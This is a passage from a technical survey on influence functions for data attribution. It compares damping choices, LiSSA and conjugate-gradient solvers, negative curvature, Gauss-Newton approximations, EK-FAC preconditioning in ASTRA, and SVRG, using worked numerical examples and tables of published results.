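Wang, Deng and colleagues also found that λ explains why TRAK's LDS had fallen when its projection kept more dimensions. TRAK projects gradients onto fewer dimensions before inverting a matrix, and keeping more of them should help because it preserves more information. But a larger projected matrix is closer to singular and needs more damping. When they tuned λ, keeping more dimensions raised the LDS.

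One proposed rule chooses λ without the retraining that LDS requires. It uses an indicator based on how a smoother version of LDS changes with λ, and it reportedly works on several standard benchmarks. That makes it the most practical of these rules when the aim is to predict retraining. Its theory covers the empirical Fisher matrix, which averages ∇L∇Lᵀ over the true labels, so using it with G is an extrapolation.

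### What the inverse adds for paraphrases

If heavy damping brings the score close to a dot product, one could use the dot product and skip the solve. Klochkov and Liu tested what this would lose. They had Claude 3 Opus write ten sentences stating historical or scientific facts, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and a paraphrase of each. They computed the gradient of OPT 1.3B's loss on each of the 20 sentences, then measured the gradient similarity and influence similarity of every pair. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the two gradients. Influence similarity is the influence score of one sentence on the other, divided by the square root of the product of their influences on themselves.

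Unrelated sentences generally had higher gradient similarity than influence similarity. With the inverse included, a sentence was consistently more similar to its paraphrase than to unrelated sentences.

For example, suppose each sentence's gradient has two parts of length 1. One lies along a steep direction with σ = 780 and is the same for all sentences, and the other lies in flat directions and depends on the fact. Two unrelated sentences then have a gradient similarity of 0.5. If the fact-specific parts of a sentence and its paraphrase have a cosine of 0.5, their gradient similarity is 0.75. With λ = 5, the shared part has a weight of 1/785 and the fact-specific part has a weight of 1/5, so the influence similarity is 0.006 for the unrelated pair and 0.50 for the paraphrase.

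Klochkov and Liu suggest that steep directions represent general features such as sentence structure, while flat ones represent more specific content. They compare the weighting to TF-IDF, a document-search formula that gives less weight to words that appear in many documents, and show that influence functions reduce to a form of TF-IDF for a model that ignores word order. *Steering by Influence* makes the related argument that the inverse favours influence specific to one concept over directions that broadly disturb the model's predictions.

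The experiment is suggestive, but it covers only ten facts and includes no retraining, and similarity between paraphrases isn't the same as influence on a model. Klochkov and Liu also don't count how often gradient similarity alone would have picked the wrong sentence. The reported step size is above the limit for OPT, as the previous section noted, so the exact settings are uncertain. At λ = 5, at most about 2,400 of OPT's 1.3 billion directions can lose more than half their weight, so if the result holds, suppressing a tiny number of common directions is enough to produce it. That could take much less computation than a full solve.

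### The case for dropping the Hessian

In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (March 2026), Yang, Yue and colleagues argue for the plain dot product, which they call the inner product. They say that a small λ may leave the matrix without a usable inverse, while a large λ makes the inverse resemble the identity, so the heavy computation it requires gains little. They claim only to recover whether an example helps or harms, not its exact influence value.

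Their main test used image datasets with labelling mistakes by human annotators. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34, removed the 5% of training images that each method scored as most harmful, retrained, and measured test accuracy. The averages over five runs, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | No removal | LiSSA | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority-vote labels | 91.62 | 92.13 | 92.42 |
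| CIFAR-10N, one annotator's labels | 90.25 | 90.98 | 90.82 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 85.66 | 85.97 | 86.31 |
| CIFAR-100N | 56.41 | 59.24 | 60.59 |
| Animal-10N | 80.54 | 81.93 | 81.19 |
| Average | 80.90 | 82.05 | 82.27 |

The inner product was more than 100 times faster than LiSSA and roughly as accurate. Its small lead in accuracy comes entirely from CIFAR-100N, and without that dataset LiSSA would be ahead by less than 0.1 points.

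The tie is hard to interpret because the main text gives neither λ nor the number of steps for LiSSA. If λ was large or the runs were short, LiSSA was computing something close to the inner product, so we would expect similar accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also tested logistic regression, where the loss is convex and the inverse exists. They attacked the model by perturbing test inputs, then flipped the labels of the training examples that scored as most harmful and retrained. Across three datasets, accuracy under attack averaged 78.4% with the inner product and 76.0% with LiSSA. LiSSA did better on the toxic-comment dataset, 73.3% to 70.4%, but on the face-attribute dataset it reached 68.7%, below the 75.3% of the model with no defence. Non-convexity can't explain that failure. Flipping a label is a much larger change than slightly adjusting an example's weight, so even an accurate influence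 score isn't guaranteed to help here.

The paper's theoretical argument is that, for a training gradient pointing in a random direction, the two scores disagree in sign with probability α/180°, where α is the angle between g and u. The 2024 preprint reports an angle of 0.66° for logistic regression on two-dimensional synthetic data, so the chance of disagreement there is 0.4%. But in the three-parameter example the angle is 50° and the chance is 28%, so the synthetic result can't be carried over to networks with condition numbers in the thousands or millions.

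A plain dot product can fail when the model is far from convergence, because the gradients are then noisy. It also does not reduce the effect of the shared directions in the paraphrase calculation.

### Which tasks need the inverse

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It compares increasingly crude approximations of the Hessian for small networks trained on 1,617 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. Better approximations consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the loss in quality came from the eigenvalues of K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. The two methods use the same eigenvectors and differ only in the eigenvalues, so K-FAC's error is in the weight it gives each direction. The inner product is the extreme case of this error because it gives every direction the same weight.

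Wang and colleagues likewise found that more accurate solves usually raised the LDS. They acknowledge that LiSSA has done worse than a plain dot product in some published comparisons, and attribute such results to solver error.

These findings are compatible with a tie in the removal test, because removing 5% of the data only requires the worst examples to rank near the bottom, in any order. LDS depends on sums of scores, so one badly overestimated score can ruin the prediction.

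For finding mislabelled data, the inner product is a sensible default, and LiSSA is worth the extra computation only if it does better. For predicting the effect of retraining, or for separating the sources of a particular fact from generally similar text, the evidence favours keeping the inverse, with a λ suited to the task and enough steps for that λ to take effect. Repeating Yang and colleagues' removal test at several values of λ, each run to convergence, would show when the inverse improves on the inner product. At very large λ, LiSSA's ranking must match the inner product's, so any gain from the inverse would appear as higher accuracy at smaller λ.

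## Negative curvature and failures on non-convex losses

The calculations so far assumed that every eigenvalue of the damped matrix is positive. That holds for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, but the exact Hessian of a trained neural network usually has some negative eigenvalues. Both solvers work by minimising the quadratic q, which has no minimum along those directions. Adding enough damping or replacing H with G restores the minimum, but the two fixes can give very different scores.

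### Where negative eigenvalues come from

The negative eigenvalues come from the term that G leaves out. For a single example, that term is the sum, over outputs, of each output's matrix of second derivatives times the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, and its eigenvalues can have either sign.

A network with two weights shows the effect. Let the output be y = ab, the target 1 and the loss ½(y − 1)². At a = b = 1.1 the output is 1.21, so the error is 0.21. G has an eigenvalue of 2.42 along the direction that raises both weights equally, and 0 along the direction that raises one and lowers the other, which barely changes their product. The extra term adds 0.21 to the first eigenvalue and subtracts 0.21 from the second, so H has eigenvalues of 2.63 and −0.21.

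If the model fit the data perfectly, H would equal G and the second eigenvalue would be zero. Large networks have many nearly flat directions like this one, and any error left on the training data can make the curvature along some of them negative. A local minimum has no negative eigenvalues, so a negative one means that training did not stop at a local minimum.

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 for a ResNet. The regularisation in the same experiments was on the order of 0.0001, far too small to offset it.

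### LiSSA drifts away

Changing the third eigenvalue of the running example from 0.1 to −0.05 gives H = diag(10, 1, −0.05), with g = (1, 1, 1) and η = 0.1 unchanged. The system Hu = g still has exactly one solution, (0.1, 1, −20), but LiSSA moves away from it because each step multiplies the error in the third coordinate by 1 − 0.1 × (−0.05) = 1.005. The error grows about 147-fold in 1,000 steps. The table compares the third coordinate with its value if the curvature were +0.05, starting from u = 0 and using the full matrix at every step.

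| Steps | Curvature +0.05 | Curvature −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 12.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 2,900 |
| 5,000 | 20.0 | 1.4 trillion |
| Exact solution | 20 | −20 |

The two runs are almost identical for the first ten steps, and after 100 steps the second still looks like a normal run in a flat direction. A short run can therefore return a finite, positive number where the exact solution is negative, with no sign of the negative curvature.

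A smaller step size η doesn't help, because the error growth depends on ηT, and a smaller η needs more iterations T to converge. Any run long enough to bring a direction with curvature +0.05 within 1% of its solution multiplies the error in a direction with curvature −0.05 by about 100.

This also distinguishes divergence caused by negative curvature from divergence caused by sampling noise. A larger batch fixes the latter but doesn't change the growth seen here. The size of each update is another sign. With the full matrix, updates shrink steadily in directions of positive curvature, but in the third coordinate here they grow by 0.5% per step.

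On a real network the growth can be much faster. If LiSSA ran on the ResNet of Schioppa and colleagues with λ = 0.01 and η = 0.003, the value Klochkov and Liu chose for ResNet-18, the error in the direction of most negative curvature would grow by 1.5% per step. After 1,000 steps it would be about three million times larger.

### Conjugate gradient steps backwards

CG divides by dᵀHd, the curvature along its search direction d, to find its step length α. With positive eigenvalues this number is always positive. On the modified example, the run is:

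| Step | dᵀHd | α | u | q(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.95 | 0.27 | (0.27, 0.27, 0.27) | −0.41 |
| 2 | 5.21 | 0.88 | (0.09, 2.26, 2.51) | −2.43 |
| 3 | −0.35 | −8.30 | (0.1, 1, −20) | 9.45 |

In the first two steps dᵀHd is positive, because each direction has enough positive curvature to outweigh the negative component. In the third step dᵀHd is negative. Along that line q is an upside-down parabola, and the formula for α gives the step to its maximum. CG therefore moves backwards along d, and q rises from −2.43 to 9.45.

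The endpoint is nevertheless the exact solution of Hu = g. It is a saddle point of q, where the slope is zero but q has neither a minimum nor a maximum. With three parameters and exact arithmetic, CG reaches it, but on a large network no error bound applies to the intermediate steps. If dᵀHd is close to zero, α becomes very large, and if it is exactly zero, the algorithm divides by zero.

A program can check the sign of dᵀHd without extra computation and stop when it is zero or negative. Here it would return the vector from step 2, whose third coordinate is 2.51. That vector is a truncated solution, and the stopping point depends on the query because the search directions start from g. Two queries on the same model may therefore get solutions of very different quality.

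Pearlmutter's alternative, minimising the squared length of Hu − g, does converge to (0.1, 1, −20), but with a condition number of 40,000.

### Damping can reverse the sign

The usual response is to add damping until the solver converges. When the eigenvalues are positive, damping shrinks every coordinate smoothly. Along a direction with eigenvalue −0.05 the weight is 1/(λ − 0.05), which behaves very differently:

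| λ | Third coordinate of the solution | LiSSA with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | Diverges |
| 0.04 | −100 | Diverges slowly |
| 0.05 | None (the system is singular) | Grows by 0.1 per step |
| 0.06 | +100 | Within 1% after about 4,600 steps |
| 0.1 | +20 | Within 1% after about 920 steps |
| 1 | +1.05 | Within 1% after about 46 steps |

Raising λ from 0.04 to 0.06 changes the third coordinate from −100 to +100. At λ = 0.1, the coordinate has the same magnitude as without damping but the opposite sign, so the score of a training example with gradient (0, 0, 1) changes from −20 to +20. Convergence implies that λ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, but it does not rule out these errors. At λ = 0.06, the solver converges to a vector dominated by one direction whose damped curvature is barely positive.

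The same arithmetic shows the drawback of damping for the ResNet with an eigenvalue of −5. At λ = 5.01, the most negative direction has a weight of 100 and a flat direction has a weight of 0.2. At λ = 10, the weights are a more reasonable 0.2 and 0.1, but damping that heavy brings the score close to a plain dot product in most directions.

Computing the scores at several values of λ would expose this kind of instability. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) follows influence through the training of a small model. It computes scores at several values of λ for one example with the damped Hessian, and also computes scores with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix.

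### Which sign describes training

Neither −20 nor +20 is a numerical mistake. They answer different questions.

Suppose the example with gradient (0, 0, 1) gets a small extra weight ε. The training loss along the third direction is −0.025δ², where δ is the distance moved, and the extra weight adds εδ. The slope of the sum is zero at δ = 20ε, which is what the influence formula predicts from a score of −20. But that point is a maximum, so gradient descent from δ = 0 moves away from it, towards negative δ, and speeds up. Its position after T steps is −ε times LiSSA's iterate, so the diverging LiSSA run describes what further training would do for as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

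Damping penalizes moving away from the trained parameters. With λ = 0.1, the penalty turns the hill into a bowl with its minimum at δ = −20ε. The score of +20 therefore matches training in sign, but its size depends on the penalty.

Schioppa and colleagues derive the classical influence formula without assuming convexity, only that H has no zero eigenvalue. They prove that for a small enough ε, there is exactly one nearby point where the gradient of the reweighted loss equals the original gradient at the trained parameters. The derivative of that point with respect to ε is −H⁻¹∇L(z). If the trained parameters are a strict local minimum, the new point is one too. If they are a saddle point, the new point is only guaranteed to be stationary, meaning that the gradient there is zero.

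The formula has a precise meaning without convexity. But convexity ensures that retraining reaches the point in question, and the two solvers need convexity to find that point by minimising q.

When H is singular, Schioppa and colleagues hold the parameters fixed along the directions with zero eigenvalues and apply the theorem to the rest. In practice they use Arnoldi iteration to find the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and keep only those. This avoids dividing by numbers near zero, but directions with large negative eigenvalues remain and still contribute with a negative sign. The method also discards the flat directions, which contained most of the solution in the original example.

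They identify a more serious limit, which is that training on the original loss and training on the reweighted loss produce parameters that move apart. Their bound on this distance grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, and they call it quite pessimistic. In their experiments, the sensitivity of the parameters to ε still grew faster than linearly with the number of steps, and the accuracy of influence predictions for BERT and ResNet models declined over training time, even when training was deterministic. They conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, but not of retraining in general. They also used influence scores to correct wrong predictions by taking a few gradient steps on influential examples.

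### Why G removes the failure

If the loss is convex in the outputs, every eigenvalue of G + λI is at least λ, for any network at any point in training. LiSSA's error can then shrink in every direction if its step size is small enough, and CG's step length is always positive.

G also helps when LiSSA samples batches. The Hessian of a small batch can have negative eigenvalues even if the average over all the data doesn't, so some steps would increase the error. A batch estimate of G never has negative eigenvalues, though too large a step can still overshoot.

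With G, every weight is positive and at most 1/λ, so an example's influence on itself, ∇L(z)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z), is always positive. Giving the example more weight therefore lowers its own predicted loss. In the modified example with undamped H, the training example with gradient (0, 0, 1) has a self-influence of −20, so giving it more weight would raise its predicted loss. A negative self-influence is a sign that the solver has inverted negative curvature.

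The size of the change depends on the network, because the eigenvalues of H don't determine those of G. If G has an eigenvalue of 0 along the third direction, the third coordinate is 10 at λ = 0.1, half of what the damped Hessian gives. At λ = 0.06 it is 17, compared with 100 for the damped Hessian.

Replacing the Hessian H with G + λI also changes what the scores measure. They now approximate PBRF, in which the model has to stay close to its old predictions and parameters. Schioppa and colleagues object that this approach relies on convexity. Their objection applies to derivations that use the full Hessian, but G only requires the loss to be convex in the outputs, which makes the PBRF objective strongly convex near the trained parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* relies on this property because a singular H has no unique response to approximate.

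### A small network where damping worked

Koh and Liang (2017) tested the damped Hessian on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained for 500,000 steps on a tenth of MNIST. The network had not converged by then, since another 500,000 steps, each on the full training set, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian also had non-positive eigenvalues, so they damped it with λ = 0.01 and solved the resulting system with CG.

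For one misclassified test image, they took the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence. They removed these one at a time, each time continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, and measured the change in test loss. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

This shows that negative curvature needn't ruin the scores, at least on a tiny network. If λ = 0.01 was enough to make H positive definite, its most negative eigenvalue must have been smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. This is easy to check at this scale because the full Hessian has fewer than seven million entries. The test also suited the method, because retraining started from the trained parameters and the correlation covered only the images with the largest scores, where the real effects are easiest to measure.

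### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far that success extends. They began with networks small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian, and trained each for 60,000 full-batch steps on Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers. For the test point with the highest loss, they removed the most influential 16.6% of training points one at a time, each time retraining for 7,500 steps from the trained parameters. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

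Four factors affected the result:

- **Weight decay**, an L2 penalty during training. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. In the second case H was singular, so they added damping of 0.001.
- **Width.** Widening the network from 8 to 50 units at a fixed depth lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.
- **Depth.** The correlation fell as they added layers, with a considerable drop at a depth of 8. In one deeper network, raising weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 restored it from 0.47 to 0.72.
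- **The solver.** Replacing the exact inverse with LiSSA lowered the correlation only marginally, though the loss was larger in deeper networks.

Inverting H exactly did not fix the influence estimates for the deep or wide networks, so solver error can't explain most of their drop in accuracy. Basu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to rising curvature, because the largest eigenvalue of H grew with depth. The largest eigenvalue doesn't show whether H also had negative eigenvalues. If it did, the exact inverse would have reversed the sign of some contributions without any visible failure.

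The evidence from Iris is also limited. The correlations cover at most 25 training points for one test point, and the weight-decay comparison varies both weight decay and damping, since only one of the two networks needed damping.

For larger networks they used LiSSA on H and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images, for 6% of the original number of steps. These are the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss:

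| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, weight decay always helped and deeper networks did worse. On CIFAR-10 the pattern was less clear, and three of the five networks scored higher without weight decay. Two unrelated rankings of 40 images would often have a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, so the lowest correlations are hard to distinguish from zero.

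The small CNN, modelled on Koh and Liang's, partly reproduced their result. With weight decay, the correlations were strong for the 100 most influential images but much weaker for images at the 30th percentile of influence. The Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

On ImageNet, influence scores for a ResNet-50 had correlations below 0.15 with retraining results for both test images tried. But the retraining results were unreliable. Training the original model for two more epochs on all the data lowered the loss on one of those images by 0.679. Removing one image out of 1.2 million probably has a much smaller effect, so this experiment can't show whether the scores were wrong.

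That problem affects other tests as well. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments, starting with convex losses, and analysed the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence scores.

### How much of the mismatch comes from the solver

Bae and colleagues measured how much the solver contributes to the mismatch between retraining from scratch and LiSSA's estimate. For 20 deleted examples per network, they went from one to the other in five steps, one for each source of mismatch. The last step replaces the trained solution of the linearised problem with LiSSA's. They measured each step by the average distance on the training set between the outputs of the networks before and after that step.

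| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver | Solver's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.007 | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.7% |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.4 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.013 | 0.1% |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.002 | 0.01% |
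| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2% |

For logistic regression, all five sources were zero to three decimal places. The shares are rough because the changes can partly cancel, so their sum is an upper bound on the total distance. Still, the solver's contribution is so small that a better solver would not have made these scores match retraining.

Bae and colleagues therefore dispute the word "fragile". In their view, the scores accurately estimate a different quantity. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the gaps, but they agreed that weight decay improves the match.

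The two groups also disagree about the warm-start gap, the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters. Basu and colleagues found that the two gave similar results, while Bae and colleagues found the gap to be among the largest sources of mismatch. Bae and colleagues point out that strong regularisation or training to convergence narrows the gap, which may explain the disagreement.

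The small solver error may not carry over to influence scores, because the experiments measured it through outputs on the training set. Errors in directions where G has no curvature don't change those outputs, so this measure misses them, however large they are. LiSSA must have made such errors on the perceptrons. With λ = 0.001, η at most 0.1 and 5,000 steps, at least 60% of the solution was still missing in the flattest directions. A query whose gradient has a large component in those directions could therefore have a much larger solver error than the table suggests. The correlations with PBRF on test losses are better evidence on this point, but the PBRF training run was limited in length and may also have stopped short in the flat directions.

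Bae and colleagues also repeated the perceptron experiments with the exact Hessian in place of G. These are the Spearman correlations between the predicted changes in test loss and PBRF:

| Dataset | With G | With H |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The comparison favours G because G + λI is the Hessian of the PBRF objective. H did worse on every dataset but did not fail outright. These networks could still have had negative curvature, because Bae and colleagues tuned the scale, which corresponds to 1/η, between 10 and 500 until LiSSA converged. At a scale of 500, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.05 would grow only about 1.6-fold in 5,000 steps, which is easy to mistake for convergence. At a scale of 10, it would grow by a factor of tens of billions in the same number of steps.

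## Preconditioning and variance reduction

Replacing H with G stops the iterates from diverging, but LiSSA still needs thousands of steps in flat directions, and each sampled batch adds noise. The standard remedies from optimisation are preconditioning, which reduces the number of steps by rescaling every direction, and variance reduction, which removes most of the sampling noise by correcting for it with an occasional pass over the full data.

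### Rescaling the steps

Preconditioning works for LiSSA much as it does for CG. Write A for G + λI, Aₜ for its value on the batch at step t, and M for the preconditioner, the easily inverted stand-in for A. The iteration becomes

u ← u − ηM⁻¹(Aₜu − g).

With the full matrix, the bracket is zero at the solution whatever M is, so a poor M slows convergence without changing the answer. The speed depends on the eigenvalues of M⁻¹A, which cluster around 1 if M approximates A well.

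In the three-parameter example, A = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and g = (1, 1, 1). Suppose the only available preconditioner is M = diag(8, 1.25, 0.2), which gets every curvature wrong, the last by a factor of two. The eigenvalues of M⁻¹A are 1.25, 0.8 and 0.5, and the condition number falls from 100 to 2.5. Starting from zero with η = 1 and the full matrix, the run is:

| Steps | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
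|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.96 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.99 | 8.75 |
| 7 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 9.92 |
| Exact | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Seven steps bring every coordinate within 1%, compared with 458 for plain LiSSA. Overestimating a curvature only slows convergence, but underestimating one can make the iteration diverge. If the last entry of M were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the matching eigenvalue of M⁻¹A would be 5, and a step with η = 1 would multiply the error by −4. Convergence would then require η below 0.4.

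Preconditioning also amplifies sampling noise. In the earlier example, where the curvature in the flat direction is randomly 0.05 or 0.15 on each step, plain LiSSA with η = 0.1 left the third coordinate with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The preconditioned run with η = 1 takes steps 50 times larger in that direction, which raises the standard deviation to about 3. So a preconditioned solver still needs a larger batch, or an η that shrinks towards the end of the run.

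### ASTRA and its EK-FAC preconditioner

Real curvature matrices need more than a diagonal M, so Wang and colleagues use EK-FAC, in an algorithm they call ASTRA.

EK-FAC approximates G one layer at a time. In a fully connected layer, the gradient of the weights on one example is the outer product of the layer's input a and the gradient s with respect to the layer's output. The layer's block of G is therefore the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. EK-FAC replaces this average with the Kronecker product of the average aaᵀ and the average ssᵀ. For a layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs, the block has about 17 billion entries, while the two averaged matrices together have about 330,000.

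The eigenvectors of a Kronecker product are the Kronecker products of its two factors' eigenvectors, so only the two small factors need decomposing. EK-FAC then re-estimates each eigenvalue as the average squared component of the gradient along that eigenvector. A program can reuse the same decomposition for every query. To apply the inverse, it rotates a vector into the eigenbasis, divides each component by its eigenvalue plus damping, and rotates back.

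EK-FAC introduces errors that extra computation cannot remove, because it ignores correlations between layers and treats a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs. For convolutional layers, it also assumes that derivatives at different image positions are uncorrelated and have the same statistics at every position.

ASTRA uses this approximation, P, only to steer the iteration. Each step does four things:

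1. Draw a batch, compute its Gauss-Newton product with u, and add λu.
2. Subtract g.
3. Multiply the result by (P + λ̃I)⁻¹, where λ̃ is the preconditioner's own damping.
4. Subtract η times that vector from u.

If u starts at 0, line 1 returns zero for any batch, so the first step gives u = η(P + λ̃I)⁻¹g. With η = 1 and λ̃ = λ, this is the answer EK-FAC gives on its own. Wang and colleagues start ASTRA from that vector, and every later step corrects it using actual products with G.

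### Settings and cost

They set λ from the training run, as described earlier, and λ̃ equal to λ. The other settings follow simple rules:

| Model | η | Batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons | 0.1λ | 256 | 200 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.01λ | 128 | 200 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | λ | 16 | 300 |

All runs use a momentum of 0.9. The perceptron and ResNet-9 runs halve η every 50 steps, while the GPT-2 runs multiply it by 0.9 every 100 steps.

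Wang and colleagues call these choices heuristics, but tying η to λ has a plausible reason behind it. If EK-FAC misses a direction of curvature σ entirely, the preconditioner scales that direction by 1/λ, so the step is safe only if η is below about λ/σ.

This caution leaves some of EK-FAC's errors uncorrected. Consider MNIST with λ = 0.0052, assuming for simplicity that P and G share eigenvectors. Where EK-FAC underestimates the damped curvature tenfold, the starting value is ten times too large, and 200 steps at the published settings bring it within about 7% of the solution. Where EK-FAC overestimates the damped curvature tenfold, the starting value is a tenth of the solution, and the same 200 steps raise it to only about 14% of the solution. If the published rates apply to the update rule as written, ASTRA on these perceptrons mostly shrinks directions that EK-FAC weighted too heavily.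 The GPT-2 settings are far more aggressive and would correct both kinds of error to within about 5%.

A run of 200 steps with batches of 256 takes 51,200 single-example products per query. Wang and colleagues describe this as small compared with the rest of an influence calculation, which includes computing a gradient for every training example. That holds for large datasets, since the number of products doesn't grow with n. On their MNIST subset of 6,144 images, the products amount to about eight passes over the data, which is more computation than the gradients take. Eight steps of conjugate gradient would take about the same computation, could use the same preconditioner, and would have no sampling noise. Conjugate gradient is the obvious comparison for datasets this small, but the experiments don't include it.

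### How well the scores predict retraining

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on seven combinations of model and data. Five used four-layer perceptrons, trained on two regression datasets, MNIST, FashionMNIST, and a version of FashionMNIST with 30% of the labels randomised and training cut to three epochs. The other two were a ResNet-9 on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images and GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 text sequences. For each combination, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and retrained the model 10 to 100 times on each half to average out the randomness of training. This required up to 10,000 retrained models per combination.

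ASTRA had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings and beat EK-FAC in almost all of them at the same damping. Ensembling, which averages the scores over models trained with different random seeds, often raised ASTRA's LDS to 0.6. It helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC, but it requires a separate decomposition and solve for each model.

The largest gain was on the ResNet-9, where ensembled ASTRA reached 0.6 against 0.25 for EK-FAC. This makes sense because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional networks. If the 0.25 was measured without ensembling, though, part of the gap comes from ensembling rather than the solver.

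On FashionMNIST, most of the improvement appeared only after ensembling. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training was the main obstacle, so a better solve on a single model helped little.

ASTRA also raised the LDS in most settings when used inside SOURCE, an attribution method that follows an example's effect through several segments of the training run. With three segments, each query needs three solves.

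ASTRA and plain LiSSA were compared for speed on one arbitrary query with ten random seeds, after the same sweep over η for each solver. The best η for ASTRA was 0.01 on all four datasets, whereas the best η for LiSSA varied. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA's LDS was still climbing slowly. A single query is weak evidence for a general speed-up, but being able to use the same η on all four datasets is a practical advantage.

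### What the flat directions contribute

To find out which directions matter for the LDS, Wang and colleagues used EK-FAC's eigenvalues to define five nested subspaces of the parameter space, from directions with eigenvalues above 0.1 to those above 0.00001. As each solver ran on MNIST and FashionMNIST, they projected its current vector onto each subspace and computed the LDS from the projected vector. They set damping to only 0.0001 so that the flat directions could affect the results.

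Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially, which explains the late rise in LiSSA's LDS mentioned earlier. The low-curvature directions also converged last with ASTRA, but with much less delay.

This suggests that early stopping is worse than "a slightly less accurate solve", as it is usually described. A run that stops once the steep directions have converged loses the part of the solution in the flat directions, which accounts for much of its predictive accuracy. With the η used for LiSSA in this experiment (0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on FashionMNIST), the implicit damping from early stopping falls to 0.0001 only after 100,000 steps on MNIST and a million on FashionMNIST. The finding also counts against methods that deliberately discard flat directions, such as the Arnoldi approach of Schioppa and colleagues.

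This comparison calls for caution. The subspaces come from EK-FAC's eigenvectors because finding the true ones would take too much computation. The small λ also exaggerates the gap between the solvers, as Wang and colleagues point out, because LiSSA needs fewer iterations when damping is heavier.

### Correcting samples with a full pass

Preconditioning does nothing about sampling noise, and can make it worse. The stochastic variance reduced gradient method, SVRG, attacks the noise directly. At intervals it stores a snapshot ũ of the current vector and computes the exact product Aũ over the whole training set. Later steps replace the sampled product Aₜu with

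Aũ + Aₜ(u − ũ).

The average over batches is still Au, so the method stays unbiased, but the sample is now used only to estimate the effect of the small difference u − ũ. Suppose the snapshot is 9 and the current value is 9.5 in the flat direction of the example, so the correct product is 0.95. A plain sample gives 0.475 or 1.425, while the corrected one gives 0.925 or 0.975, an error 19 times smaller. As u and ũ both approach the solution, the noise vanishes, so the run converges exactly without shrinking η or averaging repeats. For a linear system, each step still takes only one HVP, applied to u − ũ.

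Fisher and colleagues, whose counts for conjugate gradient and SGD appeared earlier, extend the comparison to SVRG. As before, ε is the allowed squared error, and κ is the largest curvature of any single example divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the average Hessian. The last two columns give the factor multiplying the logarithm in each formula, for n = 55,000.

| Solver | Products, up to constants | κ = 100 | κ = 1,000,000 |
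|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | n√κ log(Δ/ε) | 550,000 | 55 million |
| SGD (LiSSA) | s²/ε + κ log(κΔ/ε) | 100, plus s²/ε | 1 million, plus s²/ε |
| SVRG | (n + κ) log(κΔ/ε) | 55,100 | 1.06 million |
| Accelerated SVRG | (n + √(nκ)) log(κΔ/ε) | 57,000 | 290,000 |

SVRG keeps LiSSA's mild dependence on κ and removes the s²/ε term, which came from sampling noise. Accelerated SVRG adds a form of momentum, which helps only when κ is larger than n.

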